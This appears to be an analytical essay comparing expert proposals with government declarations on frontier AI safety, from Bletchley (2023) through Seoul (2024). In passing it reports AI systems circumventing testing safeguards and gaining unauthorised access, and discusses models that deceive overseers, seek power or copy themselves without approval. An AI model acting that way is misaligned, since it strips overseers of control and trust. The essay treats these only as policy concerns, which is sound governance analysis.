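# Why frontier AI safety commitments weaken between expert drafts and government declarations

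## How summit texts are written and how to compare their strength

Frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by governments and companies about how they will handle the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Most come from international summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Two joint calls followed in the autumn of 2026. Scientists and other specialists had often written on the same questions first. Judging whether the governments' versions are weaker requires comparing small differences in wording, which is hard without knowing how diplomats write.

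### Frontier AI and the risks at issue

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them, so what it covers changes as models improve. At the first summit, governments applied the term to models that "match or exceed" the best then in existence and to narrower systems with comparably harmful abilities (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government, 2023).

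The severe risks fall into two groups, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when somebody uses a model to help carry out an attack, such as a cyberattack. Ministers at the Seoul summit had in mind a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make or obtain chemical or biological weapons, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Loss of control is when a system escapes human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, wrote that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

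A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Its core is the risk threshold, a stated level of risk or capability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, including the risks they "deemed intolerable", as The Star reported in *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in the most extreme case.

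### The main texts

| Text | Date | Host | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | South Korea and the UK | Leaders of ten countries and the EU |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | South Korea and the UK | 16 companies, others later |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | South Korea and the UK | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU |
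| Paris Statement | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | About 60 countries |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | India | About 90 countries and international organisations |
| Call for Control | 21 September 2026 | No summit | Leaders and ministers of 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | France | Six governments, ten companies, four civil society groups |

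Some of these numbers are uncertain. The Paris figure comes from Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'*, which also reported that the UK and the United States did not sign. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports 88 endorsements for New Delhi, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* puts the total above 90. Late signatures are also common. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year afterwards, and the Paris Call remains open, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

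The last column measures breadth, the number of parties that join a text. A long list of signatories is not evidence of depth, which is how much the text requires of them.

### How a declaration is made

A declaration is a text that governments endorse jointly without taking on any legal duty. Any force it has comes from its wording and from the embarrassment governments would face for ignoring it.

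The AI summits work much like the older meetings of the G7 and G20. Those groups have no permanent secretariat and no votes, as Policy Magazine explained in *Whither the Gs?*; the country holding the presidency organises the meetings, and members generally decide by consensus. The host also writes the first draft, which gives it considerable power over length and subject. Before the 2018 G20 summit, the Argentine hosts drafted as few as three pages, while Germany's summit the year before had produced 15 pages plus supporting documents. The Argentine hosts wanted to avoid a public quarrel, but they risked producing a text too watered down to mean anything, as Caixin Global noted in *G-20 Is Working on an Endangered Species* (2018).

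Officials then comment, usually in several rounds. The European Union documents this stage unusually well because the European Commission needs the member states' approval before it signs on the Union's behalf. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records the sequence for the Paris summit. The member states authorised the Commission to negotiate on 2 December 2024. The Commission showed drafts to national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. On 4 February, six days before the summit opened, it submitted a revised final version.

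The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, is a New Delhi draft from a similar point in the process. It still has the word "number" in brackets instead of the number of countries, and "A", "B" and "C" instead of their names. Three days later, the Council circulated the version that the Commission was to endorse.

Warren and Koch (2025), in *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024*, define a communiqué as an outcome document that all the leaders negotiated and accepted by consensus. They distinguish it from a chair's summary, in which the host may express views that others do not share. Under consensus, a phrase stays in only if no government insists on removing it, which makes agreement slow. At the 2019 Osaka G20, the sherpas, the officials who negotiate for leaders, had worked for two days without a break and still had no acceptable text at 2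 a.m. They stood for the rest of the meeting to stay awake, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in *Multilateralism Is Dead. Long Live the G-7*.

Governments decide whether to sign in a separate step, when they can accept the text, refuse it or attach a remark, but have little chance to rewrite it. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave EU member states about a day to answer YES or NO to the Paris text. After short extensions, all of them voted yes. Italy added that it would decide later whether to join one initiative, a platform for public-interest AI, because it had too few details (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025).

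In New Delhi, the last step continued after the summit ended. Observers expected the declaration on a Friday, but it appeared late on Saturday with both American and Chinese endorsement, according to Fortune. A missing signature is also evidence, but it is ambiguous by itself because a government may decline to sign a text it considers too demanding or not demanding enough.

### The ladder of verbs

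Much of the bargaining is over verbs. The Global Governance Program at the University of Toronto, whose researchers have checked since 1996 whether G7 members keep their summit promises, has written down how it reads them in its *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). For these researchers a sentence is a commitment only if it is a collective, discrete, precise, politically binding and future-oriented statement of intent. They sort verbs into those that make a commitment, those that sometimes do and those that do not. Five verbs matter most in the AI texts, from strongest to weakest:

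- *Commit*. The signatories undertake to do something themselves. *Will*, *agree* and *pledge* are in the same class.
- *Resolve*. This verb is not on the Toronto list. Its nearest relative there is "are determined to", which the researchers treat as a commitment. A place just below *commit* seems fair, since *resolve* expresses a firm intention more than a promise to somebody else.
- *Encourage*. Its weight depends on who is on the receiving end. Encouraging a body that the signatories control comes close to an instruction. Encouraging companies, or countries outside the group, binds nobody.
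- *Recognise*. The signatories accept that a fact or a concern is real. "Recognize the importance" of something is not a commitment in the Toronto scheme.
- *Note*. The signatories acknowledge that something exists. A commentary on the Paris summit from eTrade for all described "noted" as falling "just short of ignoring".

Some evidence suggests that these distinctions matter after the summit. The Toronto manual summarises a study by John Kirton and Jessica Rapson (2020), who coded the verbs in more than 200 G20 commitments. Of the eight possible causes and two controls they examined, verb strength best predicted whether governments complied. Among 21 promises from the 1996 G7 summit, compliance averaged 78% for those rated more ambitious, a rating that depends mainly on the verb, and 60% for the rest.

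The gap in the 2025 figures is much larger, at 78% against 35%, mostly because the Global Governance Program halved the lower score as a penalty for weak ambition. Without the penalty, the lower score would be about 70% and the gap about eight points.

The verb is a good first indicator of a commitment's strength, but it isn't enough on its own. This evidence doesn't prove that a strong verb makes a government act, since governments may save strong verbs for things they already intend to do. There are also large exceptions among the G20 climate promises that the manual lists. A 2010 passage with "we are committed to support" reached 13% compliance, while a 2012 passage that only reiterated an old commitment reached 85%.

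Commitments weaken partly through hedges, phrases such as "as appropriate" that let a signatory decide whether a promise applies. Governments at Bletchley resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. "Act" is one of the stronger verbs used in summit texts, but the hedge lets each government decide when acting is appropriate.

### Six questions for measuring a text

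Six questions catch most of what separates a strong promise from a weak one. They are easiest to see on an invented pair of sentences. The strong one reads:

> From 1 January 2028, each signatory company will test every new frontier model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The company will withhold any model that exceeds the level in Annex A and will send the test results to the national safety institute. If the company does not comply, the institute will suspend sales of the model.

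The hedged one reads:

> We recognise the importance of safe and trustworthy AI, and encourage relevant actors to consider, where appropriate, suitable measures to address potential risks.

| Question | Strong sentence | Hedged sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text name a severe harm? | Help with a biological weapon | No, only "potential risks" |
| Does it say who must act? | Each signatory company | No, "relevant actors" could be anyone |
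| Does it use a committing verb? | "Will" | No, "recognise" and "encourage" |
| Does it set a threshold? | The level in Annex A | No |
| Does it set a date? | 1 January 2028 | No |
| Does it provide a check with a consequence? | The institute sees the results and can suspend sales | No |

The questions about the actor, the verb and the date follow the Toronto researchers fairly closely. They rank a promise with both a target and a timetable as the most ambitious sort, and they treat the passive voice as a sign of weak obligation. ("Models should be tested" leaves open who does the testing.)

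The other three address problems particular to frontier AI. A signatory can agree to manage "risks" while thinking only of biased hiring software, so it matters whether the text names biological weapons or loss of control. Without a threshold, a developer can wait until after the tests, when it has a finished product to sell, to decide how much danger is too much. Developers mostly test their own models, so a promise is hard to verify without independent evaluation, which means testing by a body that does not belong to the developer. Even independent evaluation is an incomplete check if a company faces no consequences for failing.

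A yes counts only if no hedge cancels it. Adding "where appropriate" after "will" in the strong sentence, for example, would leave six apparent yeses but hand the decision back to the company. The answers also should not be totaled into a score out of six, because governments can describe a catastrophe precisely and promise nothing about it, while a routine sentence about sending test results by a fixed date may bind a company more tightly.

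### Three kinds of comparison

An *expert-to-state change* is a difference between an expert text and the declaration that governments adopt on the same matter. An expert text is a report, statement or draft that scientists or independent specialists write before governments negotiate. Comparing the two can show that specialists asked for something governments did not promise, such as a halt at a given threshold, but not that anyone removed it, because the idea may never have entered a government draft. A scientific report also serves a different purpose from a declaration, since its writers describe risks and do not have to commit anyone to anything.

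A *draft-to-final change* is a difference between an earlier draft of a text and its adopted version. Only comparing the two shows directly that negotiators removed or added words. However, few drafts are publicly available, and the earliest of these may already be a compromise. The comparison also does not show which government asked for a change or why. Learning this requires minutes, leaks or an account from someone who was present.

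A *summit-to-summit change* is a difference between the texts adopted at two successive meetings. It shows what governments were willing to endorse at one meeting but not the other. But the participants and agenda also differ. Ten countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Declaration, while about 60 countries endorsed the Paris Statement. The Council of the European Union described the Paris agenda as broader than that of the two earlier summits, with the future of work and culture among its five topics. If a warning about biological weapons appears in one year's text but not the next, some governments may have changed their minds, or the host may have chosen a different subject for the meeting.

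## The Bletchley Declaration, November 2023

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, who hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, wanted other governments to agree in writing that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration to that effect. In the preceding weeks, two groups of scientists had published proposals for dealing with the danger, and the UK government had issued two papers on the subject. The governments accepted much of the experts' account of the risks but almost none of the scientists' proposals.

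### What the experts asked for

The least demanding text was the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks. Eight outside specialists, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, commented on it, but it represented neither their views nor government policy. It covered loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and harms to society such as biased decisions. Experts disagreed most about loss of control. Some feared that future systems would try to gain influence at the expense of human control, while many others thought this very unlikely. *Frontier AI* recommended more research and a shared international understanding of the risks, but proposed no duties for companies.

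The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was far more detailed than the declaration, and listed nine practices that companies could adopt. A company following it would set risk thresholds in advance, precise enough for different observers to agree on whether a model had crossed one. It would also decide which safeguards each threshold required and prepare to pause development if they were not ready. It would give outside evaluators enough time to test models properly before release, and access to versions without the safety features. Before training a model, the company would explain to the authorities why the risk was acceptable. However, officials stressed that they were not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination" of these policies, and left companies to decide which applied to them.

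*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), written by twenty-four researchers and other thinkers, called for governments to impose duties. It warned that people might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, which could cause large-scale loss of life or even human extinction. Until regulation was ready, it wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, specifying what they would do if they found particular dangerous capabilities in a model, and to let outsiders scrutinise them. Sixteen companies adopted a version of this idea at Seoul six months after Bletchley.

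A second group had met in October at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Its 19 signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and HongJiang Zhang, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. Their statement, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), describes AI as a possible "existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". Six people signed both texts, so the texts' similarities are not independent confirmation.

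| Measure | Bengio and colleagues | Ditchley statement | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | At least a third of the AI research budgets of big companies and public funders | At least a third of leading developers' AI research budgets, with public funding in the same proportion | No figure |
| Registration | Compulsory for frontier models | Compulsory above a capability threshold, including open-source copies | None |
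| Outside checks | Regulators test models before release | Independent audits of security and safety | Testing, but no outside tester |
| Red lines | Safety measures that companies specify in advance | Immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies | None |
| Permission to proceed | Governments ready to license or pause exceptionally capable systems | Developers satisfy regulators during training and before release | None |
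| Legal liability | For harms that developers could foresee and prevent | No proposal | None |

### What the governments adopted

The governments were most explicit about harm. In the text the UK government published, they recognised "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most advanced models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned both misuse and problems of control. The answer to the first of the six questions, whether the text names a severe harm, is therefore yes. The text is still milder than what the scientists wrote, because it mentions neither weapons nor human extinction. Sunak had said that the risks could extend to extinction, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

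The governments only partly specified who must act. They affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". But no company signed the declaration, and the governments did not say how much testing was enough, who should do it, or what they would do if a developer neglected its responsibility.

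The passage on transparency is weaker still. Governments "encourage all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans for handling potentially harmful capabilities. The verb is weak, the actors are unnamed, and "context-appropriate" lets each company decide how much to disclose. A developer could publish a single page and claim to have done what the governments asked.

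The declaration never uses the verb *commit*. Governments *resolve* four times to do something together: to cooperate on AI in general, to cooperate on frontier risks, to support a network of scientific research, and to keep talking. These resolutions include the promise to "as appropriate act" on frontier risks. "Appropriate" occurs nine times in about two pages, five of them in the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate".

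The declaration sets no threshold, though it suggests that countries might classify risks, "where appropriate", according to their own circumstances and laws. The only date it gives is 2024, when the countries plan to meet again. No body checks whether anyone has acted on the declaration, and there are no consequences for failing to do so.

Officials later described the declaration in firmer language. A minister's statement a week after the summit, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), said the declaration had "committed countries" to further collaboration on the science. This is a fair summary of the intention, but "committed" is a stronger verb than the governments had accepted.

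The declaration is hardly weaker than the UK's discussion paper. The paper called for research and a shared understanding, and the governments put both on their agenda. The declaration is much weaker than the scientists' two statements because it leaves out all of their compulsory measures.

Negotiators do not appear to have crossed out the scientists' proposals, though. British officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October. Bengio and his co-authors released their paper on 26 October, and the Ditchley group published its statement on the 31st. The deadline may have slipped, and some of the ideas were already circulating. The Ditchley meeting took place in October, and Bengio had reviewed the UK's discussion paper. But no known government draft contained licensing, compulsory registration or a spending target.

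### The draft of 16 October

Part of one earlier draft of the declaration is public. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted several sentences from a draft dated 16 October that Bloomberg had seen. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (The National, 2023) relied on the same leak, so it isn't independent confirmation. The quoted sentences can be compared with the final version.

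| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
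| What frontier developers build | "unusually powerful and potentially dangerous" | "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" |
| Measuring capabilities | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| General principle | AI "must be" safe | AI "should be" safe |
| Developers' responsibility | "particularly strong" | "particularly strong" |
| Transparency | "context-appropriate" | "context-appropriate" |

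The change to the wording on loss of control matters most. The draft described a system that works to gain power over people. The adopted phrase could apply equally to that or to a chatbot that misunderstands its instructions. The draft's wording is nearly identical to a sentence in the UK government's discussion paper, which suggests that British drafters took it from there or that the same people worked on both. This is the clearest case at Bletchley of a warning that passed from an expert paper into a government draft and then disappeared. An innocent explanation is that the discussion paper itself described the scenario as contested, and diplomats seeking consensus had good reason to avoid a prediction that scientists disputed.

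Replacing "dangerous" with "harmful" weakened the text because "dangerous capabilities" had a specific meaning in the field. The UK government had defined it in its paper for companies as the ability to cause significant harm through misuse or accident, and evaluators used it for capabilities such as helping with weapons or hacking. "Harmful" is broader, so a company could more easily meet the commitment with work on offensive language or bias. Changing "clear" metrics to "appropriate" ones also weakened the text, because developers and outsiders can disagree about what is appropriate, which makes it harder to hold a developer to the commitment.

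Still, these edits removed no duties from the quoted sentences. The text kept the reference to catastrophic harm and the developers' special responsibility. The hedge on transparency was already there by 16 October, before the last two weeks of editing. As far as the published excerpts show, most of the gap between the scientists and the governments existed before the leaked draft reached the other delegations.

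### Who shaped the wording

The public record does not show who asked for any of these changes. The UK government's press release on the day of the agreement, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), still described frontier capabilities as "potentially dangerous", as the October draft had. The edit may have come late, with the press office working from an older version, or British officials may have preferred their own wording.

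The UK's influence as host is easier to trace. Governments agreed to consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and the UK described its domestic policy in almost the same words in its paper for companies. The UK was not pressing for binding rules at home, so it probably did not arrive with a demanding text that others then weakened. It may never have wanted much stronger commitments on company duties than the declaration contains.

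According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission wanted a process for international collaboration on frontier safety, and it wanted any common approach to fit the AI legislation that the EU was then preparing. The declaration includes such a process and twice leaves room for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". This language would have suited the Commission, but also any other government that wanted to keep its own rules, including the American and Chinese governments.

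In public accounts, the United States appears mainly as the UK's rival for leadership. Sunak had announced that the UK would set up the world's first AI safety institute, and at the summit the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American one. Bloomberg took this as a sign that Washington was unwilling to let its ally lead. The rivalry was over institutions, and there is no direct evidence that it affected the declaration's wording.

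The fullest first-hand account of the preparations comes from Matt Clifford, an investor who served as Sunak's representative for the summit. In the ChinaTalk interview *Matt Clifford*, he recalled that the British team thought an international conversation about governing AI would not be credible unless they at least invited China. The decision was unpopular with some in Sunak's party. Clifford travelled to Beijing with colleagues and found that they were "pushing on an open door". Chinese researchers talked about autonomous replication and about chemical, biological and nuclear risks in much the same terms as their Western counterparts. He did not describe the bargaining over particular phrases.

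### Why 28 countries could agree

China could endorse the declaration without changing its stated policy because it had already taken a similar position in public. On 18 October, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to always remain under human control and for testing based on levels of risk. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, describes the initiative as China's most comprehensive document on international AI governance up to then. China's representative at Bletchley, Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui, repeated the call for human control and asked for a greater voice for developing countries.

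Clifford believed that timing also helped. China felt well behind in AI in late 2023, partly because of American restrictions on chip exports, and he doubted its government would have seen much reason to take part had it felt ahead. He was not sure that even this agreement would have been possible a few months later. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023), Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested a less flattering motive, that talks about safety might give China time to develop its own AI. Both explanations could be true, and neither rules out sincere concern about safety.

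The declaration also gave governments with little interest in catastrophic risk reasons to sign. It covers bias, privacy, public services and the UN's development goals, and it welcomes help for developing countries that want to build AI capacity. A delegation from Kenya or Brazil could support it for those passages alone. On catastrophe, governments only had to accept that there was a "potential" for it. They did not have to say how likely it was or what they would give up to prevent it.

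That is the critics' main objection. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a verdict of "commonplace platitudes". Jordan Schneider made the point more gently when he interviewed Clifford for ChinaTalk, saying that it is not very hard to get countries to call a new technology a big deal, and that the trouble starts when somebody proposes limits. Clifford replied, "I think that's fair." He said the organisers had always expected the global part of the summit to be "thin", and had pursued deeper cooperation among Western countries alongside it.

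That second track allows a rough test of whether the number of signatories explains the weakness. On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed on a safety testing plan with leading AI companies. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that China did not attend that day, while *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a University of Southampton commentary, says Wu was in the closed leaders' meetings. Whichever account is correct, Sunak presented the plan as an agreement among like-minded governments and companies.

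In the smaller group, companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models, which is more specific than anything in the declaration. But this agreement was hedged too. According to the UK Parliament statement, the evaluation was to be "appropriate", and countries would develop their own testing "depending on their circumstances". *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a reflection from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, judged both agreements "relatively thin on detail". The need for Chinese agreement can therefore explain only part of the weakness, since Western governments and American companies also avoided firm obligations when they negotiated among themselves.

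The objection does not settle whether a thin agreement was worth having. Clifford argued that it put some shared norms in writing while that was possible, and gave Chinese academics and companies contacts they would not otherwise have made. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Henshall that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest without becoming friends, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. But that treaty created legal duties and inspections, which Bletchley did not. Later events give some support to Clifford's view. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that by late 2024 Chinese leaders regularly praised Bletchley's role and senior officials were calling for measures to prevent loss of control. But Xi's initiative came before the summit, so Chinese policy may have been heading that way anyway.

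Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thought the breadth of support showed that countries had more room to agree than people often assumed. He was less satisfied with the safety policies companies had published at the UK's request, because they still lacked key details. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), he wrote that the real test would be cooperation on concrete steps. He wanted the next summit, in South Korea, to produce a consensus on standards and monitoring, and to settle which standards had to be international and which each country could set for itself.

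## The government texts of the Seoul summit, May 2024

The Seoul summit did not settle those standards, but governments promised to work out how much danger from an AI model is too much and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The promise appears in only one of the three texts that governments adopted on 21 and 22 May 2024. That text has more signatories than the other two, which have the same signatories as each other.

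### Three texts and who signed them

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Rishi Sunak chaired a video call of leaders on the first evening. The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, together with the European Union, endorsed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). It is the vaguest of the three texts. It refers to a "broad range of risks" without naming a severe one, and it drops Bletchley's warning about catastrophic harm. Sixteen companies announced safety commitments that day, but the leaders merely "note" them, the weakest verb on the ladder. Developers' "particularly strong responsibility" for safety in the Bletchley text became a "particular responsibility" in both the leaders' and the ministers' texts.

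The same eleven parties attached an annex on the science of AI safety, the AI Seoul Summit's Statement of Intent (2024). In it they expressed a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding. Those steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building tests together. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" appears three times on one page. The annex ends with a "shared ambition" to develop an international network that became the summit's most durable result.

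On 22 May, ministers met in person and adopted the third and longest text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). All ten countries from the leaders' session signed it, as did the EU and 17 other countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. The larger group accepted the more specific text, so adding signatories does not always make a text vaguer.

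China took part in the summit but signed none of the three. The hosts had invited it only to the ministers' session. A South Korean presidential official, quoted by The Asia Business Daily, said they had discussed invitations to the leaders' session mainly among those who attended the previous one at Bletchley. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), lists China among the governments at the ministers' session. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says China joined that day's discussions on safety but leaves it off the list of signatories. MLex, in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), also reported that China was present but not part of the agreement. The official list contradicts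 the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*, which says Chinese representatives signed the ministerial text.

None of these accounts explains why China did not sign. It may have objected to the thresholds, to something else in the text, or to its exclusion from the leaders' session. Common limits did have Chinese supporters outside government. AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that the head of Concordia AI told the summit there was an "urgent need" for consensus on international red lines.

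### The threshold promise

The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could create such risks. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

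A model could cross a threshold of this kind and still go on sale, because the threshold marks the point at which the model would be severely dangerous without safeguards, and so needs them. If tests showed that a model without safeguards could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, for example, its developer might train it to refuse such requests and screen what users ask. The ministers did not say how well those safeguards would have to work, or what should happen if no safeguard was good enough.

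They were more precise about the capabilities. The first was the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. The second was a capability or propensity "to evade human oversight". A model might do this by circumventing safeguards, manipulating and deceiving, or replicating and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The word "propensity" covers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

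On the six questions, the promise does better than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, though not by as much as the precise language suggests:

- *Severe harm.* The ministers named two, in enough detail for somebody to design tests.
- *Actor.* They took on the work themselves, but did not give it to any particular ministry, institute or international organisation.
- *Verb.* "Plan to" states an intention and is weaker than *resolve*, which the ministers used once, for supporting future scientific reports on AI risk.
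- *Threshold.* There isn't one yet, only a plan to look for it.
- *Date.* The summit in France served as a deadline. What fell due, though, was an ambition to have proposals that somebody could consider.
- *Check and consequence.* There is neither.

The ministers wrote "we are committed" four times, about an environment that favours innovation, wider access to AI resources, AI education and advancing the technology itself, but never about safety. In the safety section they "recognize", "acknowledge", "affirm" and "encourage". The governments therefore had no general objection to the language of commitment.

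As they had after Bletchley, British officials described the result more firmly than the text supported. Their press release said that 27 nations "commit" to work together on severe risks and were agreeing to develop "shared risk thresholds". The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds". The ministers had agreed only to identify thresholds, and hoped that proposals would follow.

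### The Beijing red lines

Two months before Seoul, scientists from China and the West drew up a list of things that no AI system should do, published as the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the series that began at Ditchley Park. The 24 signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they also included UK government officials. On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about it, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

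| Red line | What no AI system should do | Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Kept, as "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval |
| Power seeking | Take actions to unduly increase its power and influence | Absent |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Kept for chemical and biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors |
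| Cyberattacks | Carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Absent |
| Deception | Consistently mislead designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines | Kept, as one way of evading human oversight |

Three of the five survive as examples of severe risk. The omission of cyberattacks is odd, because governments at Bletchley had singled out cybersecurity as a special concern. The UK's AI Safety Institute was also testing models for this risk, as its director and chief technology officer wrote that November (Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*). Ministers presented their two examples as risks that "could" arise, so the list was not exhaustive, but a government that wanted to ignore cyberattacks could point to the text. The omission of power seeking is less surprising, because similar wording had already disappeared from the Bletchley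 draft.

The scientists forbade crossing a red line, while the ministers treated the same behaviour as an example of a risk that would be severe without mitigations. This change matters more than the two missing items because it allows a model that can replicate itself, as long as its developer has adequate controls. The ministers' rule is arguably more workable, since a developer may be able to stop people from using a capability that it can't remove from the model, but its effect depends entirely on what counts as adequate.

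The scientists had also proposed a way to enforce their lines. They repeated the Ditchley statement's calls for compulsory registration and for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. The ministers adopted none of these proposals. They came closest when they recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks.

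This is an expert-to-state change, and no draft of the Ministerial Statement has surfaced to show whether negotiators ever saw the missing items. The shared phrase about explicit human approval suggests that some drafters had read the Beijing text, but the evidence is weak because autonomous replication was already a common subject. Matt Clifford had heard Chinese researchers raise it before Bletchley.

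The Ministerial Statement is stronger on loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration, and closer to the experts' wording. At Bletchley, governments had referred vaguely to "unintended issues of control". Six months later, they described models that deceive their overseers and copy themselves without permission.

### How innovation and inclusivity joined safety

The first summit was called the AI Safety Summit. The second dropped "Safety" from its name, and both the leaders and the ministers called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related" goals. The public record rarely shows who asked for a change in a summit text, but South Korean officials said publicly that they had asked for this one.

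Before the summit, Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security in Seoul, told reporters that the meeting would "expand the agenda to include innovation and inclusivity on top of safety" (The Korea Times, 2024). He predicted that the leaders' agreement would name all three. Song Sang-hoon, an official at the science ministry, said that South Korea would present the three to the international community as the goals of AI governance (The Asia Business Daily, *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*). President Yoon repeated these goals when he opened the session (Yoon, 2024, *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*).

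South Korea also influenced smaller parts of the text. The ministers encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips, a passage the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada identifies as South Korea's vision for energy efficiency. The country makes chips, and Yoon wanted it to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, so it may have wanted the summit to cover more than AI's dangers. The British co-hosts had their own reasons to agree, and had already put a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation into the Bletchley Declaration.

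Critics said at the time that the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit distinctive. *The AI Seoul Summit*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found "some merit" in this criticism. It fits the leaders' declaration, where safety is one item in a long list. It fits the Ministerial Statement less well, because safety has six paragraphs there, against four for innovation and three for inclusivity, and those six include the most detailed account of severe risk that governments had yet jointly endorsed. However, the ministers used their firmest verbs for the added topics.

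### The network of safety institutes

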